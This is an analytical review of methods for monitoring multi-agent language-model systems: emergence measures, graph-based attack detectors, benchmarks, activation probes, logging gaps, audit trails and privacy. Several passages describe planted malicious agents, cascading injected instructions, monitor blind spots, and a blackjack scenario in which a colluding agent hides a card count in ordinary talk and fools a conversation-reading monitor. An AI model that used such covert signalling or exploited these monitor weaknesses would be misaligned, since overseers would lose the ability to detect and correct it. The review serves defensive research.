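Agents can coordinate without any links between them if they respond to the same feedback. Riedl (2025) tested this with a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they did better by taking on different roles.

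One of Riedl's tests uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It compares how well the group's current state predicts its next state with how well the agents' separate actions do:

S = I(group now; group next) − Σ I(agent now; group next)

A positive S means the group's state contains information about the future that the agents' separate actions do not. Suppose two agents each choose left or right at random, and the group's state is whether their choices match. If a match is always followed by a match and a mismatch by a mismatch, the group's current state predicts its next state perfectly, providing one bit of information. Neither agent's choice alone predicts anything about the group's next state, so S is 1.

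The test can miss the simplest kind of coordination. If both agents always make the same choice, and that choice determines the group's next state, either agent's choice alone predicts the next state perfectly. S is then 1 − 2 = −1. Sellers that copy each other's prices could therefore score below zero. Riedl acknowledges that overlapping information can make the score negative, and uses other tests alongside this one.

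To judge whether a score was higher than chance, Riedl compared it with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made each guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke the alignment between agents.

Across 600 games, the evidence for coordination was very strong (combined p < 10⁻¹⁶). But only about 3.5% of individual games had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. An operator could therefore use the test to show that such groups tend to coordinate, but not to determine whether a particular group is coordinating.

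Telling agents to consider what the others might do made their behaviour more stable and their roles more distinct, but did not significantly change the success rate. Groups did better when their members both shared a direction and contributed different things. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this result to argue for testing whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. The same measures would not distinguish a productive team from a successful cartel, since both benefit from complementary roles.

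### Predicting shifts in opinion

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that knowing who is connected to whom can help prediction. The researchers simulated about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents. Each group spent eight rounds discussing a mathematics problem or a political statement with two possible answers. Each link between agents was friendly or unfriendly, and agents received messages from friendly and unfriendly neighbours in separate inboxes.

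The researchers adapted a model of magnetism in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. If the two answers count as +1 and −1, the probability that an agent chooses +1 in the next round is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ), where h = aF + bU + g

F is the sum of the answers given by the agent's friendly neighbours, U is the sum of those given by its unfriendly neighbours, and g is the agent's own leaning. The researchers estimated the weights a and b from earlier discussions.

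Random guessing would score 50% on the accuracy measure. When predicting the next round, a model that used the whole group's average opinion scored 55–74%, depending on the language model and the type of question. The model that used the links scored 75–86%. Its advantage was smaller when predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions, and in some cases almost disappeared. The advantage also depended on knowing which links were friendly, which ordinary message logs don't record.

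El and colleagues also measured how much the group's average opinion, n, fluctuates over time:

χ = N × variance of |n|

N is the number of agents. The researchers ran their fitted model for 500 steps at different levels of randomness to find the level at which χ peaked. Near this level, a group can swing between indifference and strong opinions. The real groups had less randomness than at the peak, which helps explain why their opinions hardened as they talked.

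The study did not test whether a rise in χ comes before a group changes its mind, so it provides no evidence that such a rise works as an early warning. The discussions would also be too short for such a test, because each has only nine measurements of the average opinion. Groups with identical members, questions and links often reached different outcomes, which limits how well anyone could predict a particular group's outcome from its starting point.

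### From small teams to open populations

Unlike records from Moltbook, experiments can establish causes, because researchers can change some teams and leave others unchanged. Researchers could test detectors the same way, by planting a fault in half of the runs and counting the faults caught and the false alarms.

The numbers from these experiments are unlikely to hold for large populations. On the sixteen-step chain, extrapolating the growth in messages from four agents to eight gives about 103 messages for sixteen agents, more than twice the actual figure. The price increases in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* almost vanished with as few as five sellers. The thresholds at which influence suddenly spreads through a network are also hard to study in a team of eight, where every agent is at most a few steps from the others.

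Most of these teams were also much more uniform than an open population. Their agents usually ran on the same model, started together and stopped when the task ended. On an open platform, agents have different owners and schedules, and some try to avoid detection. Mixing models may matter less than the other differences. El and colleagues' method worked about as well on a group of 64 agents mixing GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although those agents still followed the researchers' script.

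A measure that fails in the laboratory will often do worse outside it, where logs are incomplete and nobody knows the right answer. Measures that fail for lack of data may be an exception. Riedl's test used only the rounds of one short game, while a marketplace could supply months of decisions by the same agents. The extra data would help only if the agents' behaviour stayed stable for long enough. It may not, since the coding teams' message counts could differ fifteenfold between two batches with the same model and instructions.

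## Benchmark tests of graph-based detectors

Since 2025, researchers have built detectors specifically for teams of language-model agents. They represent a team as a network and look for agents or patterns of influence that seem abnormal. Most also use the text of the messages, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the network data improved detection.

### GUARDIAN

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) studies teams of agents that answer a question, read one another's answers and try again for several rounds. Its detector creates a node for each agent in each round, so four agents in three rounds become twelve nodes. A link runs from an agent in one round to each agent that reads its answer in the next. Each node also carries the agent's answer, which the language model BERT converts into a list of numbers.

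The detector compresses this network into a smaller description, then rebuilds the answers and links from it. It tends to rebuild unusual answers and links less accurately than typical ones, and the agent with the largest reconstruction error has to leave the discussion. If three agents solve a problem in similar ways and a fourth argues for a different answer, the fourth will probably have the largest error, and this could happen even if it is the only one that is right.

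Zhou and colleagues used 100 questions from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, competition mathematics, fact-checking and biographies of computer scientists. Most teams had four agents. In some runs the only danger was that one agent's false statement would spread. In others, one agent had instructions to argue for a wrong answer, or an attacker altered the messages on their way to an agent. With GPT-4o, the teams got the following shares of the mathematics questions right:

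| Method | No attack | Malicious agent | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 52.3% | 45.2% | 51.1% |
| DyLAN | 76.4% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| GUARDIAN, current round only | 76.6% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GUARDIAN, with earlier rounds | 78.5% | 72.1% | 78.4% |

GUARDIAN did far better than ordinary debate, but only about two points better than DyLAN, which has no special defence and selects the most useful agents as it runs. With 100 questions, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

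The last two rows are the paper's closest test of whether temporal information helps. Across three models, three datasets and the three situations, using earlier rounds helped in 25 of 27 comparisons, by about 1.4 points on average. The gain may not come from timing, because earlier rounds also give the detector more text. The benefit could also reverse in larger teams. With GPT-3.5 on the mathematics questions, using earlier rounds raised accuracy by about 7 points with four agents but lowered it by about 8 with seven.

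These debates contain little timing information to analyse, because the agents speak in fixed rounds and an attacker who alters a message changes its text but not its sender, receiver or round.

When GUARDIAN removed an agent, it picked a faulty one 67–95% of the time, depending on the dataset and situation, with early rounds weighted more heavily. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often it removes an agent when nothing is wrong with the team.

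### How CASPIAN measures influence

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for cascades that begin when an attacker plants a malicious instruction or false information with one agent. Its program tracks influence through four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and execution. The execution channel records how long an agent takes, how much text it processes, whether it finishes and whether it reports errors.

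CASPIAN estimates influence using a form of transfer entropy. For a sender i and a receiver j, it calculates

influence = I(i's activity now; j's behaviour now | j's past behaviour)

I is mutual information, and the vertical bar means "given". In effect, the program predicts the receiver's behaviour from its own past, then measures how much the sender's activity improves the prediction. The resulting influence score measures only statistical association. Suppose a coder's messages have been long all day. If the manager sends a long message and the coder replies at length, the manager's score will be low. If the coder instead starts deleting files for the first time just after the manager mentions deleting them, the score will be higher.

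After each turn, CASPIAN combines the four channels into a matrix that shows how strongly each agent influences every other. It then calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two strongest separate patterns of influence. For example, if A influences B with a strength of 1.0, C influences D with a strength of 0.4, and there is no other influence, then λ₁ = 1.0 and λ₂ = 0.4. The coupling ratio compares them:

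R = λ₂ / λ₁

CASPIAN goes on alert when λ₁, the sum of the two values and the coupling ratio all rise in the same turn. Two possible second turns show why it looks at both growth and coupling:

| | λ₁ | λ₂ | Sum | R | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 | – |
| Turn 2, if the team just gets busier | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.40 | No |
| Turn 2, if the second pattern catches up | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.75 | Yes |

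If the team just gets busier, total influence doubles but keeps the same shape. If the second pattern catches up with the first, total influence grows by only half, but the coupling ratio nearly doubles.

An alert becomes an alarm immediately if it passes further checks. Otherwise, CASPIAN waits 1/(1 − R) turns, rounded up, and raises an alarm if it was on alert for at least half of them and one of the checks succeeded. With R = 0.75, the wait is four turns, including the first.

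Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a rising ratio (R) as a sign that patterns of influence are becoming coupled and reinforcing each other. The ratio alone can't show this. If A's influence on B rises to 1.2 and C's influence on D rises to 0.9, R rises to 0.75 even though the two pairs are still uncoupled.

The further checks should help here, but the published formulas make two of them almost impossible to fail. One check compares the relative change in R with its absolute change. In the example, R rises by 0.35, which is 88% of its earlier value. Because R cannot exceed 1, the relative increase is always larger than the absolute increase, so any increase passes. Another check requires a path whose weakest link is at least as strong as a weighted average of all the links. If a single link counts as a path, the strongest link always passes.

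Another problem is how CASPIAN rescales the matrix before calculating λ₁. If it uses each agent's total outgoing and incoming influence, as the description suggests, λ₁ is always almost exactly 1 and cannot grow. The software probably differs from the formulas, since removing the path check changed the results, so anyone who wants to use CASPIAN should check the code.

### How CASPIAN performed

The test used 727 scenarios from two collections, TAMAS and ACIArena. Of these, 558 contained an attack and 169 were harmless. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each scenario in four frameworks for agent teams (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which gave 2,908 runs.

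They compared CASPIAN with several other detectors, including GUARDIAN. One of the others, G-Safeguard, trains a neural network on labelled examples to recognise harmful agents from their messages and their place in the network. BlindGuard needs no examples of real attacks, because it learns to distinguish normal agents from artificially corrupted copies. On AutoGen, the results were:

| Detector | Attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | Attacks caught within five turns |
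|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| Language model that reads the whole record | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| BlindGuard | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| GUARDIAN | 63.2% | 49.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| Language model that reads the last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, which checks individual messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |

CASPIAN leads by a wide margin and adds less than 1% to the time each turn takes. It did less well on MetaGPT, where it caught 72–78% of attacks, depending on the type. The paper's results for LLM Debate are inconsistent, because the overall rate is 84.2% but no type of attack has a rate above 76.1%.

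The first column is based on the strongest evidence at any point in each run, so some detections may have come after the damage. The second uses the first alarm CASPIAN raised during the run, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms its alarm rule produces. The 79.2% figure therefore can't be read as early detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is about eight of the 169 harmless runs on AutoGen. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. Even if it is exactly 5%, most alarms would be false wherever attacks are rare.

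All the attacks were planted, the teams were small, and no attacker tried to evade CASPIAN. Before an attack began, runs where it would succeed looked almost the same as runs where it would fail. CASPIAN can detect a cascade as it spreads, but there is no evidence that it can identify vulnerable teams beforehand.

An operator also needs to know which agent to stop. In successful attacks, CASPIAN correctly named the agent where the attack started 73–86% of the time, depending on the framework and collection. Reachability, by contrast, gives only a list of possible sources. CASPIAN was much less reliable at reconstructing the whole cascade, correctly naming the source, the agent that amplified the attack most and the agent that passed it to the rest of the team in only 33–51% of cases.

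### What timing and wiring contribute

Venkatesh and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of CASPIAN and repeating the test. The figures below are averages over all the frameworks, so the full program scores lower here than on AutoGen alone.

| Version | Attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | Attacks caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 61.2% | 60.6% |
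| Messages, memory and tools | 75.3% | 71.2% |
| All four channels | 79.0% | 74.3% |

Memory and tools made the biggest difference, which fits Destefanis and Aste's finding that a message log can miss much of a team's coordination. But CASPIAN uses the content of those channels as well as who used them.

Adding the execution channel, the only one without content, raised detection by 3.7 points. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a signal other than content helps. But the channel mixes timing with text length and error reports, and the researchers never tested it alone.

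Other ablations indirectly support using time and structure. Knowing the receiver's past behaviour seems to help a great deal, since a version that ignored it caught 60.3% of attacks and one that used it caught 75.2%. A version that tracked only λ₁ caught 61.0%, and adding changes in the coupling ratio raised this to 69.8%, so the shape of the influence matrix evidently contains information that its overall strength does not. But CASPIAN builds that matrix largely from content, so an analyst who has only senders, receivers and times can't expect the same gain.

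The paper doesn't compare CASPIAN with motif counts, burstiness or even the number of messages per turn. CASPIAN also measures time in turns, so the actual time between two events matters only through agents' response times. Rerunning it without the content, alongside a detector that uses only activity counts, would show much more clearly what timing and network structure contribute.

### Tests by other researchers

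*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared structural detectors with simpler ones that use run length and event counts. Its main test used 376 runs from SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks. It rated detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one.

An adapted version of GUARDIAN scored 0.767, while a general-purpose detector using only length and counts scored 0.765. An adapted version of G-Safeguard scored 0.824, against 0.819 for a linear model with hand-designed features. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adapted version of GUARDIAN left out the step that rebuilds the links, so the comparison does not fully test the original.

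Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the dependencies between steps help predict failure once run length is taken into account. Failed runs on SWE-Gym tended to be shorter than successful ones. Adding information about dependencies raised the AUC by 0.147 in a model that fitted a straight line to the relationship between length and failure, but changed it by −0.005 in a model that could fit a curve. Most of the apparent benefit of dependency information therefore came from the straight line's poor fit to the effect of length.

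Structure may still help on other tasks. On tau-bench, a set of 660 runs in which agents use tools to help customers, it raised the AUC by about 0.045 with either kind of model. The links in both datasets join steps within a run, so links between agents could be either more or less informative.

The results for early detection are similar. Using only the first quarter of each SWE-Gym run, a curve based on length and counts scored 0.794, and adding structure raised the score by only 0.005. It would be harder to reach even 0.794 with a live monitor, because it wouldn't know when a run was a quarter complete.

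Planted attacks may also differ from the mistakes that agents make on their own. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 methods on unplanted mistakes in simulated escape rooms, where agents solve puzzles by finding clues, doing calculations and adjusting instruments. The researchers' software has the correct result for every step, so it can label mistakes without human or AI judges. About 20% of the 17,180 actions were wrong.

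| Method | Training examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a general-purpose classifier | Labelled mistakes and normal actions | 0.878 |
| G-Safeguard | Labelled mistakes and normal actions | 0.834 |
| DOMINANT, a general graph detector | Normal actions only | 0.702 |
| Gemma 4 language models | None | 0.54–0.60 |
| BlindGuard | Normal actions only | 0.415 |

XGBoost used durations, text lengths and the text itself, but no network data. The agents followed a fixed workflow, so their network contained little information. BlindGuard did worse than guessing, although it had an AUC of 0.815 in the CASPIAN comparison on AutoGen. It was designed to find malicious agents, so a poor score on honest mistakes doesn't mean that it fails at that task. An operator who wants to catch both malicious agents and honest mistakes would still need another detector.

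The detectors also tended to miss the first mistakes. In puzzles with several mistakes, G-Safeguard caught 17% of the first ones, 64% of those in the middle and 68% of the last. XGBoost caught more of the first mistakes, but only 38%. A detector can score well overall and still give little warning if most of its alarms come after an error has already caused others.

A detector may also need new training for each setting. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) reports that G-Safeguard, trained on synthetic attacks, had an AUC of 0.51 on runs from another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. Retraining the same network on records like those it was tested on raised the AUC to 0.70. Such retraining would be difficult for an operator with few confirmed attacks.

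No independent test of CASPIAN seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Its results on AutoGen are promising, but other researchers' tests of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard show how much a detector's accuracy can change on new data.

### Newer detectors

Several newer detectors pay more attention to how an attack spreads. *INFA-Guard* (2026) presents one that distinguishes the original attackers from the agents they have infected, which could help an operator restore infected agents instead of removing them all. If an apparently harmless agent's estimated probability of infection rises sharply, the detector checks that agent's neighbours for the likely source. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a detector that searches a network of agents over time for the suspicious part, then tries to stop the harmful influence without blocking useful information.

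Other detectors rely more heavily on content. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues argue that earlier graph-based detectors look mainly at whole sentences and overlook revealing words. Their detector, XG-Guard, summarises the theme of a discussion and measures how far each agent's sentences and individual words stray from it. Any improvement would come from reading the messages more closely, so an operator who can't read them would not benefit.

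Benchmark tests usually compare graph-based detectors only with each other, which makes it hard to tell whether the networks are necessary. *SAIGuard* (2026), for instance, compares its detector with six others, all graph-based, including G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard. Even a clear win over these would not show that a network works better than a count of messages.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

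NARCBench tests whether a detector can find signs of collusion in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Each scenario has four agents, and in some scenarios two of them have secret instructions to collude. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They combined the probe's results for all four agents in five ways.

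All five methods had an AUC of 1.00 on 50 scenarios about committee decisions, even in subject areas absent from the training data. On six new kinds of scenario, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a market, the best method had an AUC of 0.84.

The hardest case for a monitor that reads messages was a game of blackjack. One agent counted cards and hid the count in ordinary table talk, and its partner used the count to size its bets. A language model that read the conversation did no better than guessing, but the probes scored 0.90–1.00. An event log might not help either, because the agents could chat just as often without a code. The bets might reveal the scheme, but only to an analyst who also tracked the cards.

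No method was best in every case. Measuring the similarity of the four agents' activations gave a perfect score in blackjack but only 0.54 for subtler forms of collusion. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, and the colluding agents were following instructions and did not try to hide from the probes. This kind of monitoring also requires access to every model's internals, which a marketplace would rarely have for its customers' agents.

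## What can be logged, and by whom

Event logs are easier to obtain than a model's activations, but most of them have gaps. Motif counts, burstiness and reachability all assume that each agent keeps one name, that the clocks behind the timestamps agree, and that the log covers every channel through which agents affect one another. A company can come close to having such a log for its own team of agents, but usually nobody has one when agents from different companies interact.

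### How gaps distort the measures

In the eight-message log from earlier sections, A writes to B at minute 1, B to C at minute 3 and C to A at minute 4, which makes a cycle. Small faults in the log can destroy that cycle or create patterns that never existed:

| Fault | Effect on the example |
|---|---|
| A uses one name with B and another with everyone else | The cycle becomes a chain of four names. A's first message can now reach D only with a waiting limit of 37 minutes, instead of 20. |
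| B and D share an account | The messages at minutes 20, 21 and 22 become a three-agent star. A's message to B seems able to have prompted D's message to C, although D had received nothing. |
| The log loses B's message at minute 3 | The cycle disappears. With a five-minute limit, A's first message reaches only B. |
| B's clock is three minutes slow, and senders stamp their own messages | The cycle turns into a loop that can't carry anything back to A. B also seems to answer A's second message two minutes before receiving it. |

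Small losses compound because a log preserves a path only if it captures every event in it. A log that captures a random 80% of events keeps about half of all three-event motifs (0.8³ = 0.51) but only 11% of ten-event paths. In the same log, the time between actions of an agent that acts exactly once an hour would have a coefficient of variation of 0.45 instead of 0. A log that misses half of all events would roughly double the estimated threshold at which influence starts to spread widely, so the population would look safer than it is. Real losses are seldom random, though, and if one company withholds its records, every path through its agents disappears.

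Even if a log gives each agent one stable name, it may not show who owns it. Without ownership records, an analyst can mistake a company's coding agents, which interact mainly with each other, for colluders, or fake customers with the same owner for independent buyers.

Clock error matters mainly for fast programs. If every clock is within 50 milliseconds of the true time, two events can appear in the wrong order only if they happen less than 100 milliseconds apart. Language models often take seconds to reply, so that is accurate enough for them. In the E-mini market, about 70 trades took place every 100 milliseconds just before the pause in the flash crash. (A single exchange recorded them all, so their order was not in doubt.)

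Indirect channels are harder to cover. An analyst can treat a shared file as a node in the network, but only if the log includes reads as well as writes, and in Destefanis and Aste's coding runs, command-line reads left no link. If one agent posts a false review and another reads it a week later, only the website's server records the visit. Logging every price read in a market can produce too many links to narrow anything down, because nearly every seller may read every other seller's price.

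### Traffic matrices

A traffic matrix is a compact way to store who contacted whom. It has a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, use complex numbers to fit two counts into each cell:

A(i, j) = v + u√−1

Here v is the number of messages that i successfully sent to j, and u is the number that failed. If a manager sends a coder seven messages and two fail, the cell is 5 + 2√−1. The software stores only nonzero cells, which saves a lot of space because most pairs in a large population never communicate.

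The researchers keep an end-to-end matrix of original senders and final receivers, and a second matrix of every step in between. If agent 1 relays a report from agent 2 to the orchestrator, the end-to-end matrix has one entry, from agent 2 to the orchestrator. The second matrix has two entries, from agent 2 to agent 1 and from agent 1 to the orchestrator.

They tried this in a simulator where an orchestrator maps a grid of walls and open squares. The orchestrator stays in one corner and sends out subagents, which see only their immediate surroundings and report back. The four scenarios used the same map but different rules for communication:

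| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Unlimited range | All messages are in the orchestrator's row or column, and the two matrices are identical |
| Range of 20 squares, with relays | The end-to-end matrix keeps the same shape, while the other also contains the relays |
| Two subagents direct three others | Only those two exchange messages with the orchestrator |
| Range of 5 squares, with relays | Many messages fail |

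Tsoukatos and colleagues argue that any deviation from the chain of command would show up in such a matrix. That is plausible for the five subagents in their hierarchy, but they didn't test it by introducing a fault or an attack. They leave runs with thousands of subagents to future work. They list a language model as one way to control the agents but report no results with one. An operator could also catch forbidden contacts with a list of permitted pairs. Neither method would catch a harmful instruction that travels down the normal chain of command.

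Like a static network, a matrix discards the order of events. An operator could build a new matrix every minute but would still lose the order within each minute. The researchers keep the original log in a database, and anyone counting temporal motifs would need that log.

### Who sees what

No single organisation is well placed to observe a whole population:

| Observer | Can usually record | Usually lacks |
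|---|---|---|
| Company running its own team | Messages, file access, tool use, instructions | What outside agents do before and after contact |
| Platform or marketplace | Every post, trade and account on its site; often page views | Private contact elsewhere; common ownership |
| Model provider | Text and timing of requests to its own models, across many customers | Requests to other models; which agent receives the output |
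| Protocol registry | Registered names and permitted contacts; sometimes message times and sizes | Content; contact outside the protocol |
| Regulator | Whatever the law requires firms to report | Everything else, and often today's events |

A model provider may be the only party that could notice the same odd request arriving from hundreds of unrelated customers. But open-weight models run on their users' own machines, where no provider can see the requests.

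Pooling these records requires identifiers that match. When a personal assistant requests a refund, its provider may record an internal agent number, the shop an email address, and the payment company a card number. Even if all three logs were complete and accurate, the companies could be unable to tell that they had recorded the same agent.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock markets had the same problem. Regulators had to combine data from several separate systems, which was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) now joins records from all US stock and options exchanges and their member brokers.

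In Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* (2012), SEC staff say that they had largely prepared the proposal for the audit trail before the flash crash. The crash, which they say took them a very long time to analyse, strengthened the case for the trail. One adds that even 100 supercomputers would not have been enough for some of the agency's work, because the necessary data did not exist.

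The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) requires records close to what a monitor of agents would want. Every broker, exchange and customer must have a unique and consistent code. Firms must synchronise their clocks and record times to the millisecond or finer. They must also report each order so that the system can follow it from start to finish. If one broker passes an order to another, which sends it to an exchange, each may have its own number for the order. The system links these numbers and gives the whole chain one identifier.

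Building it took 14 years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the trail |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts the rule |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the industry's plan |
| January 2017 | The industry picks Thesys Technologies to run the system |
| February 2019 | FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, replaces Thesys |
| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA declare the trail fully implemented |

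It also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several rounds of savings, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. Much of the growth came from volume, since the plan assumed 14.6 trillion records a year and the system received 154 trillion events in 2024. Logging everything was expensive even though it worked out at less than $2 per million events.

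The trail is more useful to investigators than to anyone trying to stop a crash, because the rule gives firms until 8 am the next trading day to report. It also covers stocks and options but not futures, so it would not contain the E-mini trades in which the flash crash began. A system for monitoring agents could have a similar gap if it combined the records of every agent marketplace but left out email.

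Privacy objections have changed what the Consolidated Audit Trail contains. The American Securities Association, an industry group, argued that collecting investors' personal details violated their constitutional rights. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the group's president calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC began exempting firms from reporting these details in 2020 and permanently ended the requirement in January 2026. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

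On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to scrap the 2012 rule and run the trail itself, with money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that most clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

Joining agents' records would probably be harder. The trail had one main regulator, a few dozen exchanges, and brokers that already had to keep records. Agents work across industries and countries, and most of their owners don't have to report anything.

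### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would give each agent a lasting identifier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews some of them, including identifiers comparable to business registrations and a tiered system in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry linking each agent's identifier to an accountable owner, which would help with the ownership problem unless the owner is a front for someone else.

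China has built a national system that tries to keep owners accountable without making them public. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, explain how it divides the information:

1. The Ministry of Public Security verifies the owner's identity but doesn't know which agents belong to that person.
2. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which agents belong to a coded reference but not whose reference it is.
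3. Platforms and other agents can check that an agent has a verified owner, but not who it is.
4. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to obtain information from both agencies.

He and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is organisational, not mathematical, so a state that compels both agencies can identify anyone. Some of the researchers work for bodies that help run the system. They wrote before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements from real use.

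The system would still leave gaps in an event log. Services that require accountability check an agent's credentials on every call, but others can accept calls without them. Subagents that share their parent's connection inherit its link to the owner without registering separately. This link is enough to find the responsible person, but if the log also lists the subagents under their parent's name, the team would look like one very busy agent.

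By late 2026, companies could buy services that register their own agents, but no common system covered agents in general. *AI Identity* (2026) found no US federal law on AI identity and no technical standard for the whole process by which people and agents delegate tasks. In August, a US intelligence official said the government had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST, was still publishing design principles in October. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists eight standards bodies and industry organisations working on different parts of AI standards.

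Until agents are named consistently, analysts may have to match them by other features. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses the term "partial identifiers" for attributes that narrow down an agent's identity without settling it. The model an agent runs on would be one, since thousands of other agents may use the same model. Wrong matches would merge unrelated agents and create false paths, as the shared account did in the earlier example.

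Shared incident records would supply confirmed failures for training detectors, since few operators have many of their own. To test whether timing or network structure gave any warning, researchers would need each record to include a description of the harm, the time it began, the event log from before the failure and a list of the channels that nobody logged. They would also need logs from comparable periods when nothing went wrong, to measure false alarms. Companies have a reason to withhold such records, which could reveal customers, suppliers and security weaknesses.

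### The privacy case against collecting metadata

A log can reveal a lot even without the content of messages. If someone's assistant contacts a cancer clinic, then a life insurer and then a lawyer who writes wills, an observer can guess what has happened. Replacing the person's name with a code gives limited protection, because anyone who knows about one of those appointments could recognise the pattern and learn the rest. For businesses, a list of contacts can expose a planned merger or a new supplier. He and colleagues add that platforms can exploit the identities they collect, so owners have reason to worry about platforms as well as the monitor.

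Operators can reduce the exposure, but each technique weakens some of the measures:

| Technique | Makes it harder to learn | Cost to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent a new code every day | Its habits over weeks | Paths break at midnight, and long-lived closed groups disappear |
| Round times down to five minutes | Its exact routine | The example's cycle loses its order, because all three messages get the same time |
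| Publish totals for groups of agents | Who deals with whom | Nobody can trace an individual agent |
| Add random noise to published counts (differential privacy) | Whether a particular agent took part | Enough noise to hide one innocent agent can also hide a small ring |
| Delete records after a fixed period | Old behaviour | Slow cartels and long-dormant instructions are harder to find |

The right choice depends on which failure an operator is looking for. Codes that change daily would do little harm to a search for fast cascades but would ruin a search for bidding cartels, while rounded times would do the reverse.

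Another option is to leave detailed logs with the companies that recorded them, and let an investigator request only the records around a suspicious event. US securities regulators already obtain customers' names this way, and the SEC says brokers have ten business days to answer requests through its older electronic system. Keeping the logs at separate companies avoids one large target for thieves and makes mass surveillance harder. But an investigator tracing an instruction usually has to see one company's records before knowing which company to ask next. At ten business days per request, tracing it through five companies could take ten weeks.
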